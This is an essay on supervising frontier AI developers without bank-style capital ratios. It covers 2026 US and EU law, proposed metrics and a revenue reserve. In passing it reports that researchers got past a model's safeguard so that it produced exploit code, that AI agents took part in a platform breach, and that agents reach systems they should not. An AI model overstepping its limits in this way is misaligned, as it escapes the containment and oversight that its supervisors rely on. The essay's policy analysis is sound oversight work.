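# Supervising Frontier AI Without an Equivalent of Bank Capital and Liquidity Ratios

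## What bank ratios measure, and what AI supervisors have instead

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials, who can demand information, examine a bank's books and press its managers to change course. Regulation, by contrast, sets rules for all banks. Supervisors use a few ratios that large banks everywhere compute in broadly the same way. These measure how much of a bank's lending is funded with its own money and whether it has enough cash to survive a run by depositors. During 2026, legislators, AI executives and commentators proposed similar oversight for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known). These companies publish test results, safety policies and reports on some of their incidents. But developers, their critics and the government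 have no agreed numerical measure of how dangerous a developer is, or of whether it has become more dangerous since the last quarter. The question is whether officials can supervise developers without one.

### Four ratios and one small bank

A bank pays for its assets partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with equity, which shareholders own and cannot withdraw. When borrowers default, the loss falls on equity first, and depositors are at risk only after equity has run out. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets minimum standards for banks' equity and cash positions. National authorities write these standards into law, sometimes with higher minimums.

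The best-known standard is the common equity tier 1 ratio, or capital ratio for short:

*capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets*

Common equity consists of ordinary shares and retained profits, after deductions for items such as goodwill that would fetch little in a failure. To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that stands for its riskiness and adds up the results:

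*risk-weighted assets = (asset₁ × weight₁) + (asset₂ × weight₂) + …*

The Committee's standardised approach assigns a weight of 0% to the bonds of the most creditworthy governments, 30% to an ordinary home loan for 60 to 80% of the property's value, and 100% to a loan to a company without a credit rating. The minimum capital ratio is 4.5%, and a conservation buffer adds 2.5 percentage points. A bank with a ratio between 4.5% and 7% can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses, so 7% is the minimum in practice. The largest international banks must hold a further 1 to 3.5 percentage points.

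Risk weights can be wrong, and after the crisis of 2008 the Committee added a measure that ignores them:

*leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure*

Tier 1 capital is common equity plus a few other instruments that absorb losses while the bank is still running. Total exposure is the full value of every asset plus commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as undrawn credit lines. Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of total exposure.

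A bank with plenty of equity can still fail if it cannot find cash on the day its depositors want it. Two further ratios deal with that danger, and the minimum for both is 100%:

*liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day stress*

*net stable funding ratio = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding*

For the liquidity coverage ratio, the Committee specifies in advance what share of each kind of deposit to assume is withdrawn during a month of stress. The net stable funding ratio covers a year, and weights each source of funds by how likely it is to stay and each asset by how hard it would be for the bank to turn into cash.

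An example bank has assets of 100, made up of 20 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in company loans. It funds these with 5.2 of equity, 70 of retail deposits and 24.8 of short-term borrowing from other financial firms. Risk weights of 0, 30 and 100% give risk-weighted assets of 0 + 12 + 40 = 52. In the 30-day stress, a tenth of the deposits (7) leaves and lenders refuse to renew the 9 of borrowing that falls due, so 16 flows out, ignoring what borrowers pay in. Only the bonds can be sold easily. The stable funding standard counts equity in full, these deposits at 90% and the short-term borrowing at zero, which gives 68.2. It requires stable funding equal to 5% of the bonds, 65% of the mortgages and 85% of the company loans, a total of 61.

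| Ratio | Basel minimum | The example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | 4.5% (7% with the buffer) | 5.2 ÷ 52 = 10% |
| Leverage ratio | 3% | 5.2 ÷ 100 = 5.2% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 100% | 20 ÷ 16 = 125% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 100% | 68.2 ÷ 61 = 112% |

If the managers now sell the bonds and lend the 20 to companies, risk-weighted assets rise to 72, the capital ratio drops to 7.2% and the liquidity coverage ratio falls to zero. The leverage ratio stays at 5.2%, so a supervisor who watched only that ratio would miss the change.

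### What the supervisor gets from the arithmetic

The capital ratio provides four things that are easy to confuse: a common unit, a link to recorded losses, a buffer that absorbs losses, and a trigger for action.

A capital ratio is a percentage, so an official who has never visited either bank can see that one at 7.2% has a thinner cushion than one at 10%, and can see the same bank weaken from one quarter to the next. The comparison is rougher in practice because large banks may compute some of their risk weights with their own models, but any dispute is then about the inputs to a calculation whose form everyone accepts.

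The risk weights are based on a long record of loan defaults. Expected loss on a loan book is the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover, times the amount outstanding. If 2% of the example bank's company borrowers default in a year and the bank loses 40% on each, its expected loss on the 40 outstanding is 0.02 × 0.40 × 40 = 0.32. Interest income covers that loss in an ordinary year, and capital covers the larger losses of an exceptional year. A bank that wants to estimate default probabilities itself must show at least five years of data.

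If the company loans lose 3 in a bad year, roughly nine times the expected amount, equity falls from 5.2 to 2.2 and depositors lose nothing. Capital differs from most other safety indicators because the 5.2 used to measure the bank's risk is the same money that covers the loss. This partly makes up for mistakes in the risk weights, since the equity can absorb losses even if the risk was measured wrongly.

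After the loss, risk-weighted assets stand at 49 and the capital ratio at 4.49%, just under the minimum. The leverage ratio is 2.3%, also below its minimum. Limits on dividends would have begun earlier, at a loss of about 1.7. Officials can act without first debating whether the bank is in trouble, because they and the bank accepted the thresholds beforehand.

### Frontier AI law as it stood in December 2026

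The European Union has the powers that come closest to supervision. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has held enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, if necessary with access to source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to decide when to use these powers based on concerns about systemic risk, but the Act has no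 scale for that risk, and the 10²⁵ threshold measures only the computation used in training.

In the United States the binding law is state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has its own statute, SB 315. Anthropic supported all three, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes them as transparency legislation in a June 2026 essay. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and their findings on new models, and report serious incidents to the state. New York puts the office that will assess developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, treats a government power to block a dangerous model as going beyond current law.

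Congress has passed nothing comparable. A federal executive order set up a voluntary review process for advanced models, and *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) credits the order in part to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

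Even without a statute for supervising frontier AI, the US government has been able to restrict it. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same, but it still had to switch both models off worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the negotiation that followed lasted two and a half weeks, without established rules or protocol. OpenAI, which hoped to avoid the same treatment, restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted. The government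 and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was and had no shared measure to settle it, whereas a bank and its supervisor who disagree about a bad loan at least agree on how the loan affects the bank's ratio.

### The proposals of 2026

The episode encouraged plans for something more orderly. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency. Thomas (2026) had proposed such a body in April, and Google took up the idea in June. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Passing would later become a condition of deployment in the US. According to The Economist's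 *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he would also class a model as "frontier" by its scores on chosen benchmarks, where earlier proposals had used computing power. The rules would then include a measure of ability, but only to decide which companies they cover.

Amodei prefers a government agency with statutory force. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* models it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. In September he went further and promised outside experts a permanent place inside Anthropic. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026)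 notes that the evaluation group METR already has employee-like access there. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would write such embedded evaluators into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists other elements of the outline, including risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a developer must meet before continuing.

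Amodei cited bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators, and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, based a full proposal on the analogy in the *Financial Times* in September 2026. The Federal Reserve and the other American bank supervisors keep teams inside the large banks, where they meet staff, read internal documents and follow daily operations. Hughes wants the same at every frontier developer, with examiners present from the early stages of a model's design, under a new federal office that could issue binding rules. He would rotate senior examiners after three years, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor, allows them five years at one bank. He admits that bank supervisors have sometimes seen a danger and failed to act on it, and that the firms they watch can put pressure on them. His remedy is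 to hire staff who understand the technology and have the courage to use their powers. Bank supervisors already rely heavily on examiners' ratings of management, and AI supervisors would rely on them almost entirely because they would have no capital ratio to use as well.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal borrows a different part of banking law, the charter. Her framework, which she has not introduced as a bill, would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate and to renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would also certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

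The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dated 22 July 2026 (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader June discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's three tiers of duties. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ training operations would publish a report on it and tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed outside verifier with access to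 their records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hughes objects that developers would choose and pay their own assessors, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008, and that the bill creates neither a dedicated supervisor nor resident examiners.

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The coalition may not hold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new text would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build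 new models.

Two newer proposals compete with it. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill, which would let the Department of Commerce block a model only if the department persuaded a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

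None of these is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse in January, when a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes over. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 Senate votes needed to defeat a filibuster are probably within reach. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

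### Which of the four functions AI oversight has

Some figures in the bills classify companies by revenue, spending or the number of operations used in training, much as banking law classifies banks by balance sheet size. Others define a disaster, which in the FRONTIER Act means 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Neither kind measures how close a developer is to such an incident.

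The institutions that the lab chiefs cite as models do have such numbers. FINRA checks that brokers hold the minimum net capital that federal rules prescribe. FAA guidance expects an airliner's maker to show that a catastrophic failure would happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). That agency's inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The proposals for AI copy each institution but don't specify an equivalent quantity.

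| What the capital ratio supplies | Nearest AI counterpart, December 2026 | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Evaluation scores; training operations | Partial: scores do not add up across tests, and operations measure effort |
| Link to recorded losses | Incident reports to state and EU authorities | Weak: a short record with no catastrophe in it |
| Buffer that absorbs loss | None inside the developer | Missing |
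| Trigger for action | EU powers to restrict or recall; proposed US emergency orders; developers' own capability thresholds | Powers exist, an agreed level does not |

Evaluations, the structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, are the closest thing AI supervisors have to a unit of measurement. Hassabis's and Amodei's plans both depend on them. But there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Testers seldom report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate may be out of date a month later because the developer has changed the system. A bank's balance sheet also changes between reports, but the bank can recompute its ratio with the same formula.

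A supervisor of mortgage lenders can set a risk weight using thousands of defaults, including some from bad years. Baker Botts points out that the AI incidents disclosed so far include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. That is fortunate, but it leaves AI supervisors with no loss data on the events that the AI bills are meant to prevent. Lorica sees the same obstacle for insurers, who would have to price risks with little historical data.

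A frontier developer has no equivalent of the example bank's equity. It may have enough money to pay large fines and damages, but the harm would fall on people outside the company, and money cannot restore a life or recall a stolen model. The closest thing to a cushion would be public protection. Anthropic asks governments for stockpiles of protective equipment, early warning of new outbreaks and stronger defences for critical software, but none of these would be in proportion to the risk that any one developer creates. Time is a partial substitute. The liquidity coverage ratio gives a bank's managers and officials about a month to work out a rescue. Hassabis's 30-day review and Amodei's waiting period would likewise hold a model back while somebody examines it, but they would help only with harms that show up within that period.

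AI oversight already has some of what it needs for a trigger. The Commission can recall a model, the Commerce Department has in effect already done so once, and several developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The difficulty is setting the level that should trigger action. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, but the bill provides no unit for measuring either the benefits or the risk.

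## The case for agreed numbers, and proposals to build them

Under the FRONTIER Act, two licensed verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and nobody could show that either was wrong. Supporters of agreed numbers want to close this gap. They need only believe that a rough number that every developer computes the same way would work better than official judgement alone, even if nobody can measure a model's danger precisely.

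### What a shared number would add

Bank supervisors had a commercial reason to agree on one ratio. The first Basel accord, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), sought to bring national capital rules together. One of its aims, kept in the amended text (Basel Committee, 2001), was to treat banks in different countries consistently so that international banks would compete on more equal terms. AI developers face a similar problem. If one company tests a model for three months and its rival for three weeks, the first loses time in the market, and officials have no common scale for crediting the extra testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a comment on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that state laws, the EU's code of practice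 and companies' voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

A number would also leave a record that others can check. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* treats discretion as a key element of supervision. Discretion lets an official respond to a danger that rule-writers did not foresee, but the company affected needs something to contest. Suppose an official writes that a model's autonomy score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 because the developer gave it unrestricted network access. A court can ask whether the developer did so and whether the published guide assigns 0.8 to such access. If the official writes only that the model has become too dangerous, the court has little to examine. Khan notes that US agencies cannot revise binding requirements at will, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to consult the public and give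 reasons for each change.

The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had no such record behind them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard this kind of "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Even if every official acted fairly, outsiders could not tell whether the final terms reflected the danger of the models or the companies' standing with the administration. With an agreed test, officials could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker rival models and published the scores.

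Having to report a number would also change how developers assess risk internally. Engineers who vaguely believe that an agent could not do much damage would have to write down 0.1, with a range and a reason, and an examiner could ask a year later why the figure was 0.3 in the spring. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants similar quarterly filings on how far developers have automated their own research. The filings would focus on metrics that an auditor can check, and developers would have to disclose any material change within four business days.

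All of these benefits depend on who writes the definitions. Khan argues that the audits, thresholds and transparency reports in OpenAI's framework all need measurement methods that do not exist yet, so the duties cannot bind until somebody develops them. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent, because four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Under the framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, would develop the methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Lorica raises the same concern about tests of internal models, asking who would set the criteria. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral funders pay for the specifications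 of "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing tools.

### Mehta's three metrics

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley, goes as far as providing formulas. It borrows from the "macro-prudential" measures that bank supervisors adopted after 2008 to protect the banking system as a whole. The proposal, presented in July, covers models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Staff often get the most capable versions first, and most legal duties apply only when a product reaches the market.

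The design has two layers. In the first, company test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse. It passes them to working groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models, each with a response plan that it agreed on beforehand. The second layer consists of three metrics. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if a model went wrong:

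*ECAR = C × A × R*

C is the number of operations used to train the model. A is an autonomy factor between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. R, also between 0 and 1, is a reach factor for the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. A model trained with 5×10²⁶ operations, with A = 0.8 and R = 0.1, scores 4×10²⁵ weighted operations.

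Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults:

*CRTH = sum of (hours × independence weight × access weight)*

The independence weight is above 0 and at most 1. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can see the model's full internals, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it (train it further), 0.4 for those with a faster version of the ordinary programming interface, and 0.2 for those with only the ordinary interface. Suppose a developer's own staff, with an independence weight of 0.3, spend 500 hours testing with full access, and a fully independent team spends 200 hours on the faster interface. The staff contribute 500 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 150 weighted hours and the independent team contributes 200 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 80, so the 700 hours worked count as 230.

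The weights give the developer a useful incentive to open the model's internals to the outside team. If it did, the same 200 hours would count in full and the total would rise to 350. Its own staff would have to work another 400 hours to raise the total as much. But the hours count equally whether the testers find a serious flaw or nothing. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer and claims only that the safety of an untested one is more uncertain. Mehta would also discount hours spent on attacks that other testers have already exhausted.

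The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves under pressure. Evaluators give the model hostile prompts and long tasks from a standing set of tests, then record whether it keeps refusing what it should refuse, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta does not specify how to combine these results into one score.

### From scores to restrictions

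A bank meets a higher capital requirement with more equity, whereas a developer with a high ECAR, or a low score on the other two metrics, would meet its requirement with safeguards such as network isolation, fewer tools for the model, a slower rollout and more independent audits. ECAR therefore corresponds to risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the capital ratio. The safeguards take the place of equity, the numerator, but they have no common unit, so an official cannot calculate a ratio.

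Mehta scales the restrictions in two further ways. First, companies whose failure would have consequences across the industry would be classed as Systemically Important AI Institutions, modeled on the category for the largest international banks, and face stricter requirements based on their overall footprint. Second, all requirements would tighten when the industry speeds up, as measured by a Capability Surge Index. The index tracks how fast the combined ECAR of those institutions is growing, how many models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. Bank supervisors similarly use the gap between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend when deciding whether to demand extra capital. In both cases officials keep the final decision but must justify it publicly against a common figure.

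Mehta defines A and R relative to the current leaders, which weakens the index. If every developer gave its agents twice as much freedom within a year, the most autonomous one would still score A = 1, and combined ECAR would rise only with training compute. The change would have to show up in the index's other two inputs. An unchanged model would score lower as its rivals' agents gained freedom. Mehta sees the moving scale as an advantage for industry-wide oversight, but it makes comparisons of the same developer over time unreliable, and such comparisons are one of the main uses a supervisor has for a ratio.

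The paper works through the example of Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 employees use. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code on its own. It also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so it has greater reach than an isolated model. Mehta estimates A at 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and R at 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The supervisor uses the upper end of both ranges, so uncertainty counts against the developer.

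| Metric | Model X | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR, best estimate | 3×10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15×10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5×10²⁵ |
| ECAR, upper estimate | 3×10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4×10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5×10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 360 + 196 + 32 = 588 hours | At least 1,000 |
| ARS | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The company's own staff worked 1,200 of the hours, contractors 400 and a national AI safety institute 80. Model X lands in the top tier and misses both other limits. The developer would have to restrict the model's outgoing network connections to an approved list, suspend its access to the pipeline until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and submit to an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier.

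The top-tier result depends on the upper estimate of R, although Mehta attributes it to partial disclosure of the agent's tool access, which widened the range for A. With R at its upper end and A at its best estimate, the score is 5.25×10²⁵, still in the top tier. With A at its upper end and R at its best estimate, the score is 3.8×10²⁵, below the top tier. In this example, the developer would gain more by documenting which systems depend on its agent than by disclosing more about its tool access.

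The restrictions also affect the score. Model X had a higher R because it could write to the pipeline, and the supervisor's first response is to suspend that access. If the upper estimate of R then dropped to 0.10, ECAR would be 2.6×10²⁵, and the developer could ask for relief, arguing that the restrictions had worked. By contrast, a bank that raises more equity still has the same loans with the same risk weights. The compulsory evaluation would delay the developer's request, but a safer rule would be to score the model as if the restrictions were absent.

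### Gaming and other failures

Mehta lists seven ways in which the scheme could fail.

| Failure | Main remedies in the paper |
|---|---|
| Developers capture the regulator | Waiting periods before officials join developers, disclosure of private meetings, in-house experts |
| The government uses the reports to spy on developers or coerce them | Legal limits on the use of data, court review, expiry dates for the powers |
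| Compliance costs shut out small developers | Duties in proportion to capability, grants, free compliance tools |
| Some countries stay outside | Shared minimum standards, mutual recognition, export controls |
| Strict rules slow useful research or drive it underground | A scope limited to frontier projects, cost-benefit reviews |
| Developers race to finish before rules tighten, or hide progress | Gradual tightening based on past data, penalties for misreporting |
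| Developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Standard tables for A and R, double disclosure, outside audits |

Mehta considers the last of these the most important and borrows a remedy from banking. Banks that calculate risk weights with their own models have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. The latest Basel rules therefore stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach. A developer would likewise publish its own ECAR next to one calculated from standard tables, and auditors could investigate a large gap.

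Standard tables would make examiners agree, which a court or a rival developer needs in order to check for favouritism, but the agreed figures could still be wrong. If the table assigns R = 0.1 to every internal research agent, every examiner will report 0.1, even for an agent that could reach half of the company's products.

### The cost of a wrong guess

The model with 5×10²⁶ training operations scores 2×10²⁵ if R is 0.05, 4×10²⁵ if R is 0.1, and 8×10²⁵ if R is 0.2. The top tier starts at 5×10²⁵, so the model enters it at R = 0.125. An examiner would have to distinguish 0.12 from 0.13, but Mehta's range for Model X runs from 0.10 to 0.25.

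Bank ratios are less sensitive to a single mistake because risk-weighted assets are a sum. If the example bank's mortgages should have had a weight of 60% instead of 30%, its risk-weighted assets would rise from 52 to 64 and its capital ratio would fall from 10% to 8.1%. By contrast, doubling one factor in ECAR doubles the score.

The worst case is a model that its developer wrongly believes to be isolated. ECAR approaches zero as R does, however capable the model is. Mehta anticipates this with a small minimum R for models above a capability threshold, and with a new score whenever a model's reach changes. But the 5×10²⁶ model stays out of the top tier unless the minimum is at least 0.125, which is close to the best estimate of R for Model X, an agent connected to a production pipeline. A minimum that high would remove most of the distinction between isolated and connected models. A lower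 one would leave the model lightly restricted until somebody noticed it had got out. A new score helps only if the developer knows the reach has changed, and agents do reach places where they should not be. OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) mentions.

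According to Mehta, a low CRTH or a low ARS would each tighten the restrictions, so the scheme need not fail if R is wrong. In the worked example, however, the limits of 1,000 hours and 0.75 apply to deployments in the top ECAR tier. Unless lower tiers also had demanding limits, underestimating R would relax the testing requirements that might have exposed the mistake.

### Weights without a loss record

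The usual defence is that banks' risk weights are estimates too, and supervisors have used them for decades. This has some force, because the weights that large banks compute themselves, under the approach explained in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), can differ for similar loans. For Mehta, the value of such a number comes from making somebody produce and document an estimate, attaching restrictions to it and exposing it to outside review. None of this requires the estimate to be accurate at first.

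But banks can check their estimates against actual defaults. If a bank expects 2% of its company borrowers to default and sees 4% default for several years, it knows its figure was too low. An autonomy factor of 0.7 predicts no particular number of accidents, so a year with few accidents does not confirm it, and a year with many would not show what the factor should have been. The access weights have the same problem. Mehta calls them placeholders, and no data show that an hour with full access is worth five with the ordinary interface.

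Mehta hopes to correct the metrics through a voluntary pilot, with exercises that simulate events such as an insider stealing a model. The exercises would measure how quickly the clearinghouse sorts reports, how many developers adopt the fixes, how long an intruder stays undetected and how good the disclosures are. These are sensible tests of the reporting system, but they would not show whether a model that scores 6×10²⁵ is more dangerous than one that scores 3×10²⁵. An easier first step would be to have several teams score the same deployment independently, which would at least show how much A and R vary with the examiner. The alternative, a probabilistic risk model that links each step from hazard to harm, needs its own data.

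Mehta considers the criticism that the scheme would borrow the appearance of rigour from banking and so give false assurance. Auditors cannot reconcile capability like an item on a balance sheet, no market continuously prices a developer's danger, and AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters while credit cycles last years. Mehta responds that the metrics are provisional, to be calibrated and possibly disproved in a pilot. This is a reasonable case for collecting the numbers but a weaker one for letting them trigger restrictions automatically, since the paper contains no experiments and every threshold in its worked example is illustrative.

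### A reserve out of token revenue

A second proposal is closer to banking because its buffer is money. Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed on the forum LessWrong that developers hold a reserve proportional to their revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text they bill customers for. The percentage would depend on how far outsiders can verify a model. A specialised model with formal proofs for more than 80% of its outputs would need a reserve of 1–3% of token revenue. A general model that had passed standard evaluations and outside attacks would need 5–10%. An autonomous model whose reasoning nobody can verify would need 20–35% or more.

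For a developer that earns $20 billion a year from tokens, the middle tier would require a reserve of $1–2 billion and the highest tier $4–7 billion. Chatwell expects investors to mark down companies with large reserves, which would give managers a financial reason to make models easier to verify. The scheme would also strengthen the position of safety researchers, who now depend on the developer for their salaries and shares. Chatwell thinks the scheme would work better than insurance, which pays out after a loss and would need an active market in misalignment risk to adjust its premiums in advance.

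The percentages are illustrative and rest on no loss data. Basing the reserve on token revenue is also a problem. A model that a developer keeps for its own researchers earns no such revenue and would need no reserve, although these are the models that worry Mehta most. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would set aside very little, and a developer that halved its prices without gaining customers would halve its reserve without changing the model. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, makes a related proposal that developers jointly cover damages too large for the one that caused them. A formula with inputs such as computing power and AI revenue would set their shares, as one does for the premiums that American banks pay for deposit insurance. Both schemes use the size of a business as a proxy for the danger of its models.

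### When money cannot absorb the loss

The example bank's equity covered its bad year, but a $7 billion reserve would do little for the victims of an AI catastrophe. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the reserve would cover about 0.04% of that. Pooling would help cover larger losses, but only up to a point. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* warns that rare AI failures could exceed what the insurance market can absorb, and proposes catastrophe bonds to bring in more investors.

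Another problem is that some harms are permanent, and no amount of money can repair them. An October 2026 op-ed on Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds, compensation funds and capital requirements all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, so only licensing, testing and the power to stop a company beforehand can deal with a catastrophe. Khan says much the same about liability for a biological attack or a loss of control.

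When a reader raised this objection, Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more but defended the reserve as an incentive, since policymakers can control a company's finances and may have no other way to influence it. On this view, the reserve does not have to cover the damage, only make dangerous models less profitable. The incentive may be weak. Raising the reserve from 10% to 20% would make the developer with $20 billion in token revenue hold an extra $2 billion. The company would still own that money and would lose only what it could have earned elsewhere. At a return of 10% a year, that is $200 million, or 1% of token revenue. Managers who expect a more autonomous model to raise sales by a tenth would probably accept that cost.

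Mehta's restrictions avoid part of the objection because they apply before any harm occurs. But Mehta concedes that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to banks after their buffers fail, but nobody can do the equivalent once a misaligned system has spread. The restrictions therefore have to be strict enough in advance, which depends on an accurate score. A developer that underestimated R has only the light restrictions that came with its low score, whereas a bank with mistaken risk weights still has its equity.

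## The case for supervision by judgement

Supporters of supervision by judgement accept that nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is. They still want officials to watch developers closely, with the right to see almost everything and the power to act on their conclusions. Their main precedent is banking, where much of an examiner's work has little to do with ratios. Their case rests on what examiners could discover. For example, an examiner with access to a developer's network could find that a supposedly isolated model is connected to a production pipeline, whatever reach factor the developer had reported.

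### What bank examiners do

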